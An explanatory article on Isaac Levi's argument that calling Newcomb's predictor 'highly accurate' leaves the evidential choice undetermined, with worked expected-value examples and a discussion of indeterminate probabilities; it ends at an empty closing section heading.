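# Isaac Levi's "Newcomb's Many Problems": how the predictor's accuracy bears on the choice

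## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does it say about the predictor?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. A predictor with an excellent record guesses whether someone will take one box or two, and uses that guess to decide whether to put a large prize in one of the boxes. The person then chooses. Two principles that both seem like common sense lead to opposite choices. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in the early 1960s, and Robert Nozick introduced it to his fellow philosophers in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

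Most writers since then have argued over which of the two principles is at fault. Isaac Levi (1930–2018) raised a more basic objection, that calling the predictor highly accurate leaves out figures that one of the principles needs. Levi was John Dewey Professor of Philosophy at Columbia University and, as Seidenfeld recounts in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, saw decision theory at work in all kinds of large philosophical problems. *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975) appeared in the journal *Theory and Decision*, and Hooker, Leach and McClennen (1978) reprinted it in *Foundations and Applications of Decision Theory*.

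### The set-up

There are two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor forecast this choice some time earlier. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the closed box, and if it forecast two-boxing, it put nothing there. To prevent evasion, Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the closed box empty if it expects the chooser to decide by a coin toss or some other random event. The chooser knows these rules but not the forecast.

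| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's 1969 essay describes the predictor's reliability in words only. The chooser has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. It has often forecast the chooser's decisions correctly and, so far as the chooser knows, has never got one wrong. It has also often been right about other people, many of them similar to the chooser, who faced the same choice. This record leads the chooser to believe that the forecast will "almost certainly" be correct.

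Nozick's description of the predictor's record is looser than it first seems. The predictor has never been wrong about the chooser's own past decisions, but Nozick claims only that it was often right about other people who faced the boxes, which leaves room for mistakes. He doesn't say how many of those people took one box and how many took two, or whether the predictor was wrong more often about one group. He also gave no figure when he retold the problem in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The percentages come from later writers. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, use 90% and explain in a note that they chose a number so they could do calculations.

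### The argument for two-boxing

One of the two arguments doesn't depend on the predictor's reliability. By the time of the choice, the million is either in the closed box or it isn't. If it is, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way. Under the dominance principle, a chooser should take an act that does better in every possible state, so the chooser should take both boxes.

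A physicist who wrote to *Scientific American* suggested that the closed box might have no definite contents until someone opens it, much as an electron, on some accounts, has no definite path until someone measures it. Nozick replied with a variant in which the far side of the box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. The contents are then settled, but the chooser still can't see them and seems to face the same decision as before.

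Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study for an exam because he thinks studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. So dominance reasoning requires that the states don't depend on the act, and "depend" can be meant causally or evidentially. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser's act has no influence on what is in the closed box, but it is very good evidence of what is there.

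### Conditional probability and the argument for one-boxing

Conditional probability is the standard measure of that kind of evidence. The probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is the probability that X and Y are both true, divided by the probability of Y (which must not be zero).

The order of the two letters matters. Suppose it rains on 10 days out of 100, and a man carries an umbrella on 9 of the rainy days and 27 of the 90 dry ones. The probability that he has the umbrella given that it rains is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The probability that it rains given that he has the umbrella is 9 out of 36, or 25%. Both fractions count the same nine days, but the first is a share of the rainy days and the second is a share of the umbrella days. Getting from one figure to the other requires knowing how common rain is compared with umbrellas.

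The argument for one-boxing uses the probability of each forecast given each choice. If the chooser takes both boxes, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and left the closed box empty, so the chooser gets $1,000. If the chooser takes only the closed box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that, and the chooser gets $1 million. The argument compares the two acts by their expected value, which is the sum of each act's possible payoffs multiplied by their probabilities. With a good enough predictor, one-boxing has a far higher expected value.

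Many readers found this convincing. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. (Philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39% chose two boxes and 31% chose one.) Some of the one-boxers took the dominance argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor, but Nozick thought this reading too simple. A convinced two-boxer expects the predictor to have foreseen his choice and left the closed box empty, and still thinks that taking both is better.

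### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists have since developed each side of the dispute into a general theory. Under both theories, the chooser should maximise an expected value, but they use different probabilities to calculate it.

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on the act. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, the value of an act A is

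EV(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A & Sᵢ)

Here u(A & Sᵢ) is how good it is to do A when the state is Sᵢ, and Σ means the sum over all the states. Richard Jeffrey set out a theory of this type in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best, leaving aside what the act merely indicates. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested a way to do this, which was to replace the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional statement:

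EU(A) = Σ P(A > Sᵢ) × u(A & Sᵢ)

The expression A > Sᵢ means "if A were performed, Sᵢ would obtain". Because the choice has no effect on the forecast, the probability that the million would be there if the chooser one-boxed is the same as the probability x that it is there, and the same holds for two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000x + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever x is. This is the same verdict that dominance gives, and the calculation does not use the predictor's accuracy.

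Lewis later gave a version without these conditionals. It averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on the chooser's act, and its result for Newcomb's problem is the same. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published Stalnaker's idea, and the distinction between the two theories, in the 1978 volume that reprinted Levi's paper. These labels were therefore not yet standard when Levi was writing in 1975.

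The best-known support for the causal side is Nozick's case of a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease, and T did not carry the gene for it. According to a well-confirmed theory, the gene also makes people tend towards scholarly life. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing baseball would make it less likely that S is his father, and so less likely that he will die young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" because taking up baseball can't change who the man's father is, even though the conditional probabilities are correct.

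Nozick himself warned against assuming too quickly that the case carries over to the boxes. Whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who relies on a parallel has to explain why the hard case is harder. One-boxers point out that people who one-box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that this is an odd problem in which the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, thinks it rational to take the extra thousand no matter how reliable the predictor is.

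### The usual calculation

For an evidential decision theorist, then, accuracy matters, and the usual calculation represents it by a single number, p. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever way the chooser goes, the expected values are

- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

Schmidtz and Wright calculate that at 90% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of $101,000, with $900 coming from the cases where the predictor is right and $100,100 from the cases where it is wrong. If p is the predictor's accuracy, the two expected values are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. The chooser should therefore be indifferent at 50.05% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss, and one-boxing is ahead at any higher accuracy.

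Many of the people who wrote to *Scientific American* did this calculation and saw no further difficulty. As Nozick observed, they were treating the value of money as proportional to its amount. On other assumptions the cut-off changes. Lewis's general formula for it is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If r is 0.001, the cut-off is 0.5005. For someone to whom the thousand is worth a tenth as much as the million, perhaps because of an urgent debt, it is 0.55. Even 0.55 is low for a predictor who inspires enormous confidence, so on this calculation it hardly seems to matter that Nozick's story doesn't specify the predictor's accuracy.

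The calculation assumes that p, the probability that the predictor is right, is the same for a one-boxer and a two-boxer. This is easier to see if the columns of the payoff table show whether the forecast was right or wrong, instead of what it was. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Neither act dominates in this table, and the "right" column has a single probability only if the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser. Nozick made this assumption explicitly in his 1974 retelling, with the words "let us assume" in a parenthesis. The later textbook-style table in Schmidtz and Wright uses 0.9 for both the probability of a one-box forecast given one-boxing and the probability of a two-box forecast given two-boxing.

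The description of the predictor doesn't guarantee that these two numbers are equal. A being that has often been right about other people could have been better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. Lewis allows for this by applying his threshold of 50.05% to the average of the two accuracies. The chooser still needs both figures, or at least their average, and both are probabilities of a correct forecast given the choice. Levi objects that "right 90% of the time" may just as naturally describe the probability of the choice given the forecast, which doesn't determine the figures in the calculation. Schmidtz and Wright mention this objection in a footnote before setting it aside.

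## Why can a highly accurate predictor leave the best choice open?

Suppose a predictor has made 1,000 forecasts about one-boxers and two-boxers and got 900 right. Its overall accuracy, across both groups, is 90%. To calculate expected values, an evidential decision theorist instead needs its accuracy by choice, meaning the share of one-boxers it predicted correctly (a) and the share of two-boxers it predicted correctly (b).

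If q is the share of people who one-box, overall accuracy (c) is a weighted average of the two:

c = q × a + (1 − q) × b

When nearly everybody makes the same choice, this average depends almost entirely on how well the predictor does with the majority. It could be wrong about almost all of the few people who choose differently and still have an excellent record.

### Levi's argument

Levi's objection in *Newcomb's Many Problems* relies on this gap. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a statistician's analysis of the problem, summarises the argument in a footnote. On Neal's account, it goes like this:

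1. To call the predictor highly accurate is to say that the probability of a correct forecast is close to 1.
2. This can be true without the predictor being highly accurate about one-boxers and also highly accurate about two-boxers, if the numbers of people making each choice are very different.
3. Evidential decision theory needs the accuracy for each choice.
4. So the problem, as stated, has no determinate solution.

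Nozick's wording allows the first step. The chooser in his story is nearly certain that the forecast is correct, but need not be nearly certain that it is correct given each choice. A lifelong two-boxer could be that confident because he expects the predictor to have recognised him as one, without having any idea how accurately the predictor identifies one-boxers. Recent versions of the problem can be just as unspecific. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) mentions only "a highly accurate predictor" in a short statement meant to capture what most authors see as the essence of the problem.

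A figure like 90% can also describe accuracy by prediction, which is the share of one-box forecasts, or of two-box forecasts, that come true. Here too, the chooser can know the figure without knowing the probability of each forecast given each choice. But knowing accuracy by prediction for both kinds of forecast is more informative than knowing overall accuracy.

### The condition for one-boxing

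With separate accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers, the expected values are

- one-boxing: a × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: b × $1,000 + (1 − b) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − b × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher value exactly when

a + b > 1.001

This is Lewis's condition that the average of the two accuracies must be above 50.05%, written as a sum. Another way to write it is a − (1 − b) > 0.001. Here a is the probability that the million is in the closed box given one-boxing, and 1 − b is the probability that it is there given two-boxing. So evidential decision theory favours one-boxing when the million is likelier given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by more than one part in a thousand. (The thousandth comes from the open box, which holds a thousandth of the big prize.)

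The predictor must therefore be able to tell one-boxers from two-boxers, at least slightly. A long list of correct forecasts is usually, but not always, good evidence of that ability.

If a and b are equal, overall accuracy equals their shared value, however many people choose each way. The usual calculation relies on this equality. Neal makes it an explicit condition of the problem, using a single probability R of a correct forecast for both kinds of chooser, and regards this as a natural way to meet Levi's objection.

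### Three predictors that are right 90% of the time

The table uses invented tallies, not Levi's, to show what the 90% figure can leave out. Each predictor has faced 1,000 people and made 900 correct forecasts.

| Predictor | One-boxers foreseen | Two-boxers foreseen | Expected value of one-boxing | Expected value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate about both | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
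| Always forecasts two-boxing | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Always right about one-boxers | 800 of 800 | 100 of 200 | $1,000,000 | $501,000 |

The equally accurate predictor gives the familiar result. Both accuracies are 0.9, their sum is 1.8, and one-boxing is far ahead.

The predictor that always forecasts two-boxing scores 90% only because 900 of the 1,000 people take both boxes. It never puts the million in the closed box, so the one-boxers leave with nothing and the two-boxers leave with $1,000. Its accuracy is 0 for one-boxers and 1 for two-boxers, and the sum is just short of the 1.001 above which evidential decision theory favors one-boxing. An evidential decision theorist who knew these figures would therefore take both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would anyway, even though the predictor's overall accuracy is the same as before.

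A predictor that varies its forecasts can be even worse for one-boxers than one that always gives the same answer, which arguably is hardly a predictor. Suppose 950 people take both boxes and 50 take one. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for 50 people, all of whom take both boxes. It is wrong about those 50 and about all 50 one-boxers, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. One-boxing now has an expected value of zero. Two-boxing is worth about $53,600, far more than the $1,000 in the open box, because 50 of the 950 two-boxers also find the million.

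One-boxing can still have the higher average payoff when the predictor's two accuracies differ. For example, if a predictor is always right about one-boxers (a = 1) but right about only half of two-boxers (b = 0.5), one-boxers get $1,000,000, while two-boxers average $501,000 because half of them find the million. Two-boxing has the higher average payoff only if the predictor's two failure rates, 1 − a and 1 − b, add up to more than 0.999, and in this example they add up to 0.5.

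### When overall accuracy is enough

The predictor that always forecasts two-boxing can be highly accurate only if one-boxers are rare. If both choices are common enough, high overall accuracy determines the best choice for an evidential decision theorist, and the cut-off is easy to find.

Let r be the share of people who make the rarer choice. The share of wrong forecasts is 1 − c. The worst distribution of mistakes, from the point of view of one-boxing, puts all of them on the smaller group, since each mistake there lowers the group's accuracy by more than it would in the larger group. If the smaller group is big enough to contain all the mistakes, the predictor's accuracy is then 1 − (1 − c)/r for that group and 1 for the other. The sum is 2 − (1 − c)/r, which is greater than 1.001 exactly when

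r > (1 − c)/0.999

For 90% overall accuracy to guarantee that one-boxing has the higher expected value, just over 10% of people must make the rarer choice. With 1,000 people, 101 one-boxers are enough. Even if all 100 mistakes are about one-boxers, the predictor gets one of the 101 right, so one-boxing has an expected value of about $9,900, against $1,000 for two-boxing. With 100 one-boxers and the same 100 mistakes, one-boxing has an expected value of $0. At 99% accuracy, the required share falls to about 1%, and at 99.9% it falls to about 0.1%.

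To meet the cut-off, the predictor must be right more often than someone who always forecasts the more common choice, give or take a tiny amount for the open box. That person is right with probability 1 − r. A 90% record is therefore impressive when people split evenly, but when 90% of them take both boxes, always forecasting that choice would do just as well.

If r is below the cut-off, the best choice depends on which group the predictor got wrong. Suppose there are 100 one-boxers, 900 two-boxers and 100 mistakes. If the mistakes are all about one-boxers, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. If they are all about two-boxers, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing about $112,000. The overall accuracy and the number of people making each choice are the same in both cases, so knowing them isn't always enough to calculate the best choice.

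Polls suggest that such a lopsided crowd wouldn't arise among ordinary readers. Johnson (2025), in *Newcomb's Paradox*, cites a 2016 *Guardian* poll with 31,854 votes, in which 53.5% chose only the closed box and 46.5% chose both. With that split, any overall accuracy above about 53.5% would favour one-boxing. But answering a newspaper poll is not the same as facing real boxes, and a chooser who has only Nozick's story can't rule out a lopsided crowd.

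### Can the chooser use the probability of his own choice?

So far q has been the share of one-boxers in a population. If q were instead the chooser's own probability that he will one-box, c would become his personal confidence that the forecast is correct. Levi came to reject probabilities of this kind, arguing in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that a person who is deciding between options should not assign probabilities to choosing them.

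Levi's argument about betting can be applied to the boxes. Suppose the chooser prefers one-boxing, and someone offers him a bet that pays $100 if he one-boxes. Since the choice is his, he can accept the bet, take only the closed box and collect. He should be willing to pay any price up to $100, so his fair betting rate on one-boxing is 1. If that rate is also his probability, he is already certain that he will one-box. Two-boxing is then no longer a serious possibility for him, so a theory of rational choice has no option left to rule out.

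The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that being ready to take a bet together with an act does not imply being ready to take the bet on its own. Levi replied that someone who considers the bet on its own is no longer treating the act as his to choose, but is predicting it as an observer might. He claimed that the probabilities such a person assigns to the act are useless for deliberation, not that the person is incoherent. The argument also assumes, as Levi pointed out, that a fair betting rate measures probability.

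Levi dated his defence of this view to 1997, so the 1975 paper shouldn't be read as depending on it. But the view does affect how a chooser could fill the gap the paper describes, because a chooser who has no probability for his own one-boxing can't obtain a by dividing by it, as the definition of conditional probability requires. He needs some other source for the probability of each forecast given each choice, such as the predictor's record with other people. Neal uses separate notation for the probabilities of an outside observer who has seen past frequencies and those of the person deciding.

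In some set-ups, the chooser can work out the probabilities from the description. Johnson quotes one from Levi's 1982 follow-up, "A Note on Newcombmania", where Levi calls it a "pseudo Newcomb problem". Well before the choice, a demon draws one opaque box at random from each of two urns. Of the 100 boxes in each urn, 10 in the first and 90 in the second hold a million dollars each. The person can take the box from the second urn, or the box from the first urn plus a transparent box with $1,000. The expected values are $900,000 and $101,000, the same as with the equally accurate predictor, and the person can calculate them without knowing what other people chose. But the act determines which opaque box the person receives, so a causal decision theorist would also take the single box, and the conflict with dominance disappears.

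### What about a perfect predictor?

If the predictor has never made a mistake and some people have made each choice, its accuracy is 1 for both one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Overall accuracy is enough to determine the best choice, however few people made the rarer one.

A predictor's high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that taking one box has the higher expected value. If 999,999 people in a million take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 99.9999% of the time, yet two-boxing still has the higher expected value. Making two-boxers more common pushes the predictor's overall accuracy as close to 100% as one likes, while its accuracy about one-boxers stays at zero. In this example, one-boxing comes to have the higher expected value only if overall accuracy reaches exactly 100% and the group still includes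 at least one one-boxer.

Even a perfect record doesn't show how accurately the predictor foresees one-boxing if nobody has taken just one box. Suppose 1,000 people all took both boxes and the predictor foresaw it each time. Its accuracy for one-boxers is then zero out of zero, which is undefined. Neal excludes this case by requiring that any restriction on who takes part leave some people who would make each choice. Without such a condition, a predictor could have a perfect record only because no one-boxers took part.

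### Accuracy by prediction

Suppose instead that 90% of one-box forecasts come true, and 90% of two-box forecasts do too. As with the rain and the umbrella, we also need to know how common each forecast is before we can work out how often the predictor is right about people who take one box and how often it is right about people who take two.

If the predictor makes 500 forecasts of each kind, the tallies match those of the equally accurate predictor. Suppose instead that it forecasts one-boxing 100 times and two-boxing 900 times. Of the 100 people it expects to one-box, 90 do. Of the 900 it expects to two-box, 810 do and 90 take one box. That makes 180 one-boxers, of whom it foresaw 90, and 820 two-boxers, of whom it foresaw 810, or 98.8%. So a predictor whose forecasts of either kind are 90% reliable may foresee only half of the one-boxers. One-boxing still has the higher expected value,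 at $500,000 against about $13,200 for two-boxing.

There is a general reason why the verdict survives. Let m and n be the accuracies of one-box and two-box forecasts, and let s be the share of forecasts that are for one-boxing. Then, as long as both forecasts and both choices occur,

a + b − 1 = (m + n − 1) × s(1 − s) / (q(1 − q))

The fraction on the right is always positive, so if the accuracies by prediction add up to more than 1, the accuracies by choice do too. That is, if a one-box forecast makes one-boxing likelier, then one-boxing makes a one-box forecast likelier. Two-boxing can then have the higher expected payoff only if the sum of a and b is between 1 and 1.001. If each forecast is right 90% of the time, this requires one of the two forecasts to be made less than about once in 9,000 cases.

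Suppose, for example, that only 10 of 100,000 forecasts are for one-boxing, and nine of those are correct. The other 99,990 forecasts are for two-boxing, and 10% of them are wrong, which adds 9,999 one-boxers. Almost every one-boxer therefore finds the closed box empty. The expected value of one-boxing is about $899, and that of two-boxing is about $1,011.

If the 90% describes accuracy by prediction, the chooser still lacks some information, but that information would rarely change the answer, provided that both kinds of forecast are 90% reliable. A figure for only one kind is much less helpful. The predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right in 90% of its two-box forecasts and has never made a one-box forecast. The predictor whose 50 one-box forecasts were all about two-boxers is right in almost 95% of its two-box forecasts, and its failure appears only in the figure for its one-box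 forecasts.

A chooser who knows only that the predictor is "highly accurate" can't tell which of these tallies is correct. Levi had already developed a way to represent such ignorance with a set of probability functions instead of a single one in "On Indeterminate Probabilities" (1974), which *Newcomb's Many Problems* cites.

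## What should a chooser do when the accuracy for each choice is unknown?

Levi thought that a rational person who lacks a probability need not make a best guess and calculate with it. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes two meanings of a range such as "between 2% and 90%". The probability is imprecise if the person has an exact probability but can state it only roughly, and indeterminate if there is no exact probability behind the range. "Strict Bayesians", as Levi calls them, accept only imprecision.

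### A set of probabilities instead of one

Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, explains the theory from his 1974 paper with a tennis example taken from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. A spectator, Miss Julie, knows that the players in one match are equally good, so she gives each a 0.5 probability of winning. She knows nothing about the players in another match, so she could use 0.5 again but doesn't have to. Levi allows her to treat a range of probabilities as permissible, meaning that she may use any of them to calculate expected values.

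Gärdenfors and Sahlin treated these probabilities more like rival hypotheses, which a person can rank by reliability and discard if they are unreliable enough. Levi argued that this leads to a contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, for example, suppose a chooser is sure that his probability of a correct forecast given one-boxing should be either 0.9 or 0.02, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. The average is 0.46, so he should calculate with 0.46, even though he has already ruled out every number except 0.9 and 0.02.

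Levi avoids this by distinguishing chances from a person's own probabilities. The chance that the predictor recognises a one-boxer is a fact about the predictor, so the chooser can be right or wrong about it. The chooser's probability is an average of the chances he thinks possible, weighted by how likely he takes each to be. If his evidence doesn't settle the weights, he may leave several weightings open, each giving a different average. These averages are neither true nor false, so he can't call one more probable than another.

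### Admissible acts and security

In Levi's theory, an act is admissible on the expected-value test if it has the highest expected value under at least one permitted probability function. If several acts pass, the chooser takes the one with the greatest security, meaning the one whose worst possible outcome is best.

Suppose Miss Julie's permitted probabilities for player 1 winning run from 3/8 to 5/8, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if he wins. She should buy it if it costs less than 37.5 cents and refuse it if it costs more than 62.5 cents. At prices in between, both options are admissible, but she should refuse because only buying could lose her money.

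Suppose a chooser knows that the predictor foresees 95% of two-boxers (b = 0.95), but knows only that the share of one-boxers it foresees (a) is between 2% and 90%. Two-boxing has an expected value of $51,000. One-boxing has an expected value between $20,000 and $900,000, which is higher than that of two-boxing when a is above 0.051. Both acts are therefore admissible. The worst outcome of one-boxing is $0 and the worst outcome of two-boxing is $1,000, so two-boxing is better on security.

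This applies Levi's general rule. In *La indeterminación de la racionalidad*, Pailos quotes Levi's 1975 conclusion that, for someone who maximises expected utility, "no recommendation can be made concerning what X should do" without more details. Pailos does not attribute a further argument from security to Levi, but he uses one himself for a chooser who faces a fallible predictor and has no sign that he will meet the boxes again. Pailos recommends that this chooser make the worst case as good as possible, which guarantees at least $1,000.

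Security, measured by payoffs, always favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so a chooser who follows Levi's rule will one-box only if one-boxing has the higher expected value under every permitted function. The choice therefore depends on the lowest permitted value of a. If that value were 0.06 instead of 0.02, one-boxing would have an expected value of at least $60,000 and would be the only admissible act, even though it could still leave the chooser with nothing.

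Two-boxing wins on security only if the chooser is extremely unsure about a, and not merely because he doesn't know the true chance. Choosing it can look too cautious, since in the example one-boxing is worth at most $31,000 less than two-boxing and could be worth $849,000 more. But a chooser who calls the low values of a unlikely needs some basis for giving them less weight, and if he has one, he should not permit weightings that put nearly all the weight on them. Miss Julie's range of 3/8 to 5/8 comes from such a limit. She treats every chance from 0 to 1 as possible, but no chance may get less than half, or more than one and a half times, the weight that an even spread would give it. With the same limits on chances between 0.02 and 0.9, the chooser's permitted values of a would run only from 0.35 to 0.57, so one-boxing would be worth at least $350,000 and would win easily.

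### What counts as the worst outcome?

Levi allowed more than one rational way to measure security. The chooser can compare the smallest sums of money he might receive, as above. He can also work out the expected value of each act for every chance he thinks possible, and compare the lowest values. In the example, two-boxing is better by this measure too, because its lowest expected value is $51,000 and one-boxing's is $20,000.

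The choice can change if the accuracy for two-boxers is uncertain too. If b can lie anywhere from 0.95 to 0.999 and a keeps the same range as before, the expected value of two-boxing lies between $2,000 and $51,000, and both acts are again admissible. Comparing the smallest payoffs still favours two-boxing, but comparing the lowest expected values now favours one-boxing, whose lowest is $20,000 against $2,000 for two-boxing.

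Levi also describes a person who does not divide an act's outcome into cases. For this person, an act's security is its range of permitted expected values, and security may not settle the choice. Levi thought few people would measure security this way, but he would not call those who did irrational. He thought that how a person measures security expresses their values, much like the utilities they assign to outcomes. Two choosers with the same evidence could therefore both follow the rule and make different choices.

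### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

The chooser might try to narrow the range by working out the accuracy for each choice from other figures. Pailos reproduces three tallies from Levi's 1975 paper in which 90% of forecasts of each kind come true. One-box forecasts make up about 0.01% of the total in the first tally, 50% in the second and 99.99% in the third. One-boxing has the higher expected value only in the 50% case. To know which tally applies, the chooser needs a probability for the forecast.

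If s is the chooser's probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and each forecast is 90% reliable, then his probability that he will one-box is 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). This is 50% for s = 0.5 and 18% for s = 0.1. He therefore can't adopt a value for s without also adopting a probability for his own choice. Deriving the accuracy for each choice from the overall accuracy raises the same difficulty, because overall accuracy is an average weighted by the probability of each choice.

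Levi objects to this step. He argues, mainly from the betting argument described earlier, that a person who is deliberating should not assign probabilities to his own options. He allows that someone could have such probabilities without using them to calculate expected values, but in that case he considers them "a useless epiphenomenon". Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that a decision maker takes the act he likes most, however probable it is. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives Levi's and Spohn's claims from a general principle against circularity in choice, similar to the principles that Bertrand Russell and others used against logical paradoxes.

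Levi concludes that if the chooser has to derive accuracy by choice from accuracy by prediction in this way, he does not face a proper decision problem. Rabinowicz, who had also attacked the betting argument, replied that the thesis matters less than Levi supposed, because it counts against Jeffrey's theory, which assigns probabilities to acts, but not against a theory that starts with the probabilities of consequences given each act. Levi accepted that the second kind of theory survives. So a chooser who learns a and b directly can calculate as usual, without a probability for his own choice.

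In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether. He argues that a person can be certain he will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational. Until he works that out, the inadmissible options remain serious possibilities for him. Many people who face Newcomb's boxes are in this position because they find both arguments appealing. Levi could say that an ideally rational person would see the answer at once, but Hájek replies that such a person wouldn't deliberate at all. A person can also be certain that he won't take an option and still be able to take it.

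Hájek also denies that betting rates always measure probabilities. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, because the bet would keep him awake. A bet on one's own choice can similarly interfere with the choice. This is a good reason not to infer the chooser's probability from his betting rate. Levi acknowledged that his argument depends on this inference.

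Hájek also objects that a ban on probabilities for one's own choices would rule out other probabilities too. If he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he holidays in Iraq, then his probability that she will worry is also his probability that he will go. With Newcomb's predictor, the million is in the closed box almost exactly when the chooser takes only that box. If the chooser may not have a probability for his choice, it is hard to see how he could have one for the contents of the box.

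### Can other people's choices supply the missing figures?

Hájek thinks a person usually has plenty of evidence about what he will choose, including his own past choices and those of similar people in similar situations. Someone who has watched the predictor at work could count how many people took one box and how many of those choices it predicted. This is consistent with Levi's thesis, since the chooser is not one of the people counted.

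Levi lets the chooser apply the tally to himself only if he has reason to think that the other things he knows about himself don't matter. Miss Julie, for example, may know a player's chance of winning under certain conditions, and also know that today's match is in the Swedish city of Lund. She may use that chance only if she can assume that playing in Lund makes no difference to it. The chooser may know that he has read a lot of decision theory and has always argued for two-boxing, which the tally leaves out. Even if the predictor foresaw 90% of all one-boxers, it may have done much worse with the few who had been two-boxers until the last minute, so he can't use 0.9 for a without reason to think he is no different from the rest.

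But he can have a value for a without having a probability for his own choice. Hájek argues that the usual definition of a conditional probability as a ratio is too narrow, because the probability of a proposition given itself should be 1 even if the proposition has no probability of its own. He would rather treat conditional probabilities as basic. On that view, the predictor's record could provide both accuracies even if Levi's thesis is correct.

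### When only the conditional probabilities are precise

Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, describes a case where the chooser knows these accuracies but still lacks a probability for the million. He calls evidence "unspecific" if it does not justify a precise probability, and borrows an example from Scott Sturgeon. A box contains coloured balls, some with red spots. Exactly three are blue, and one of those has a red spot. If you draw a ball and learn only that it is blue, the probability that it is spotted is 1/3. But if you don't know its colour, the evidence does not justify any precise probability that it is spotted.

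Borchert thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. A detailed record of 10,000 cases could justify precise probabilities for each forecast given each choice, but the chooser couldn't learn from it how likely it is that the million is in front of him now. Borchert thinks a probability of 0.5 is unwarranted, even if it seems the only figure that isn't arbitrary, because the chooser doesn't have equal evidence for and against the million being there. The chooser could calculate a figure from the probability of his own choice, but Borchert considers it a mistake to let a belief about what one will do help justify doing it.

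So an evidential decision theorist can calculate expected values, but a causal decision theorist can't, because the causal formula needs an unconditional probability. Borchert says that the causal formula alone therefore doesn't determine a choice. This is easy to fix here, since two-boxing has a causal expected value $1,000 higher than one-boxing whatever the probability of the million. Borchert suggests adding dominance, or a rule against any act that has a lower expected value than some other act under every coherent probability function. Levi's admissibility test, if applied to causal expected values, also allows only two-boxing, so security isn't needed.

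Borchert credits Levi's 1975 paper with essentially this point, that the unconditional probabilities are missing. Neal and Pailos instead read it as being about missing probabilities conditional on the choice. The two readings are compatible, because the chooser lacks both when he knows only how reliable each kind of forecast is. If he also had an unconditional probability for the forecast, he could calculate the probabilities conditional on his choice.

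Applying Levi's test to causal expected values works less well in a case that Borchert takes from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. A person can take a red box, a blue box or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever box it expected the person not to take, or $50 in each if it expected the person to take the envelope. Since the boxes hold $100 in total, their causal expected values add up to $100, and at least one must be $50 or more. The envelope therefore never has the highest value, and the test rules it out as inadmissible before the person can consider that it is the only option that guarantees him some money.

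Under a rival rule, Γ-maximin, the person chooses the act whose lowest expected value is highest, without first excluding any acts. This can favor the envelope, which is always worth $40, because either box might be worth as little as $0. But Levi's own calculations use probabilities conditional on the act. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about people who take the red box and 90% of the time about people who take the blue box, each box is worth at most $10, so the envelope is the only admissible choice.

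## Does stating the accuracy for each choice remove the puzzle?

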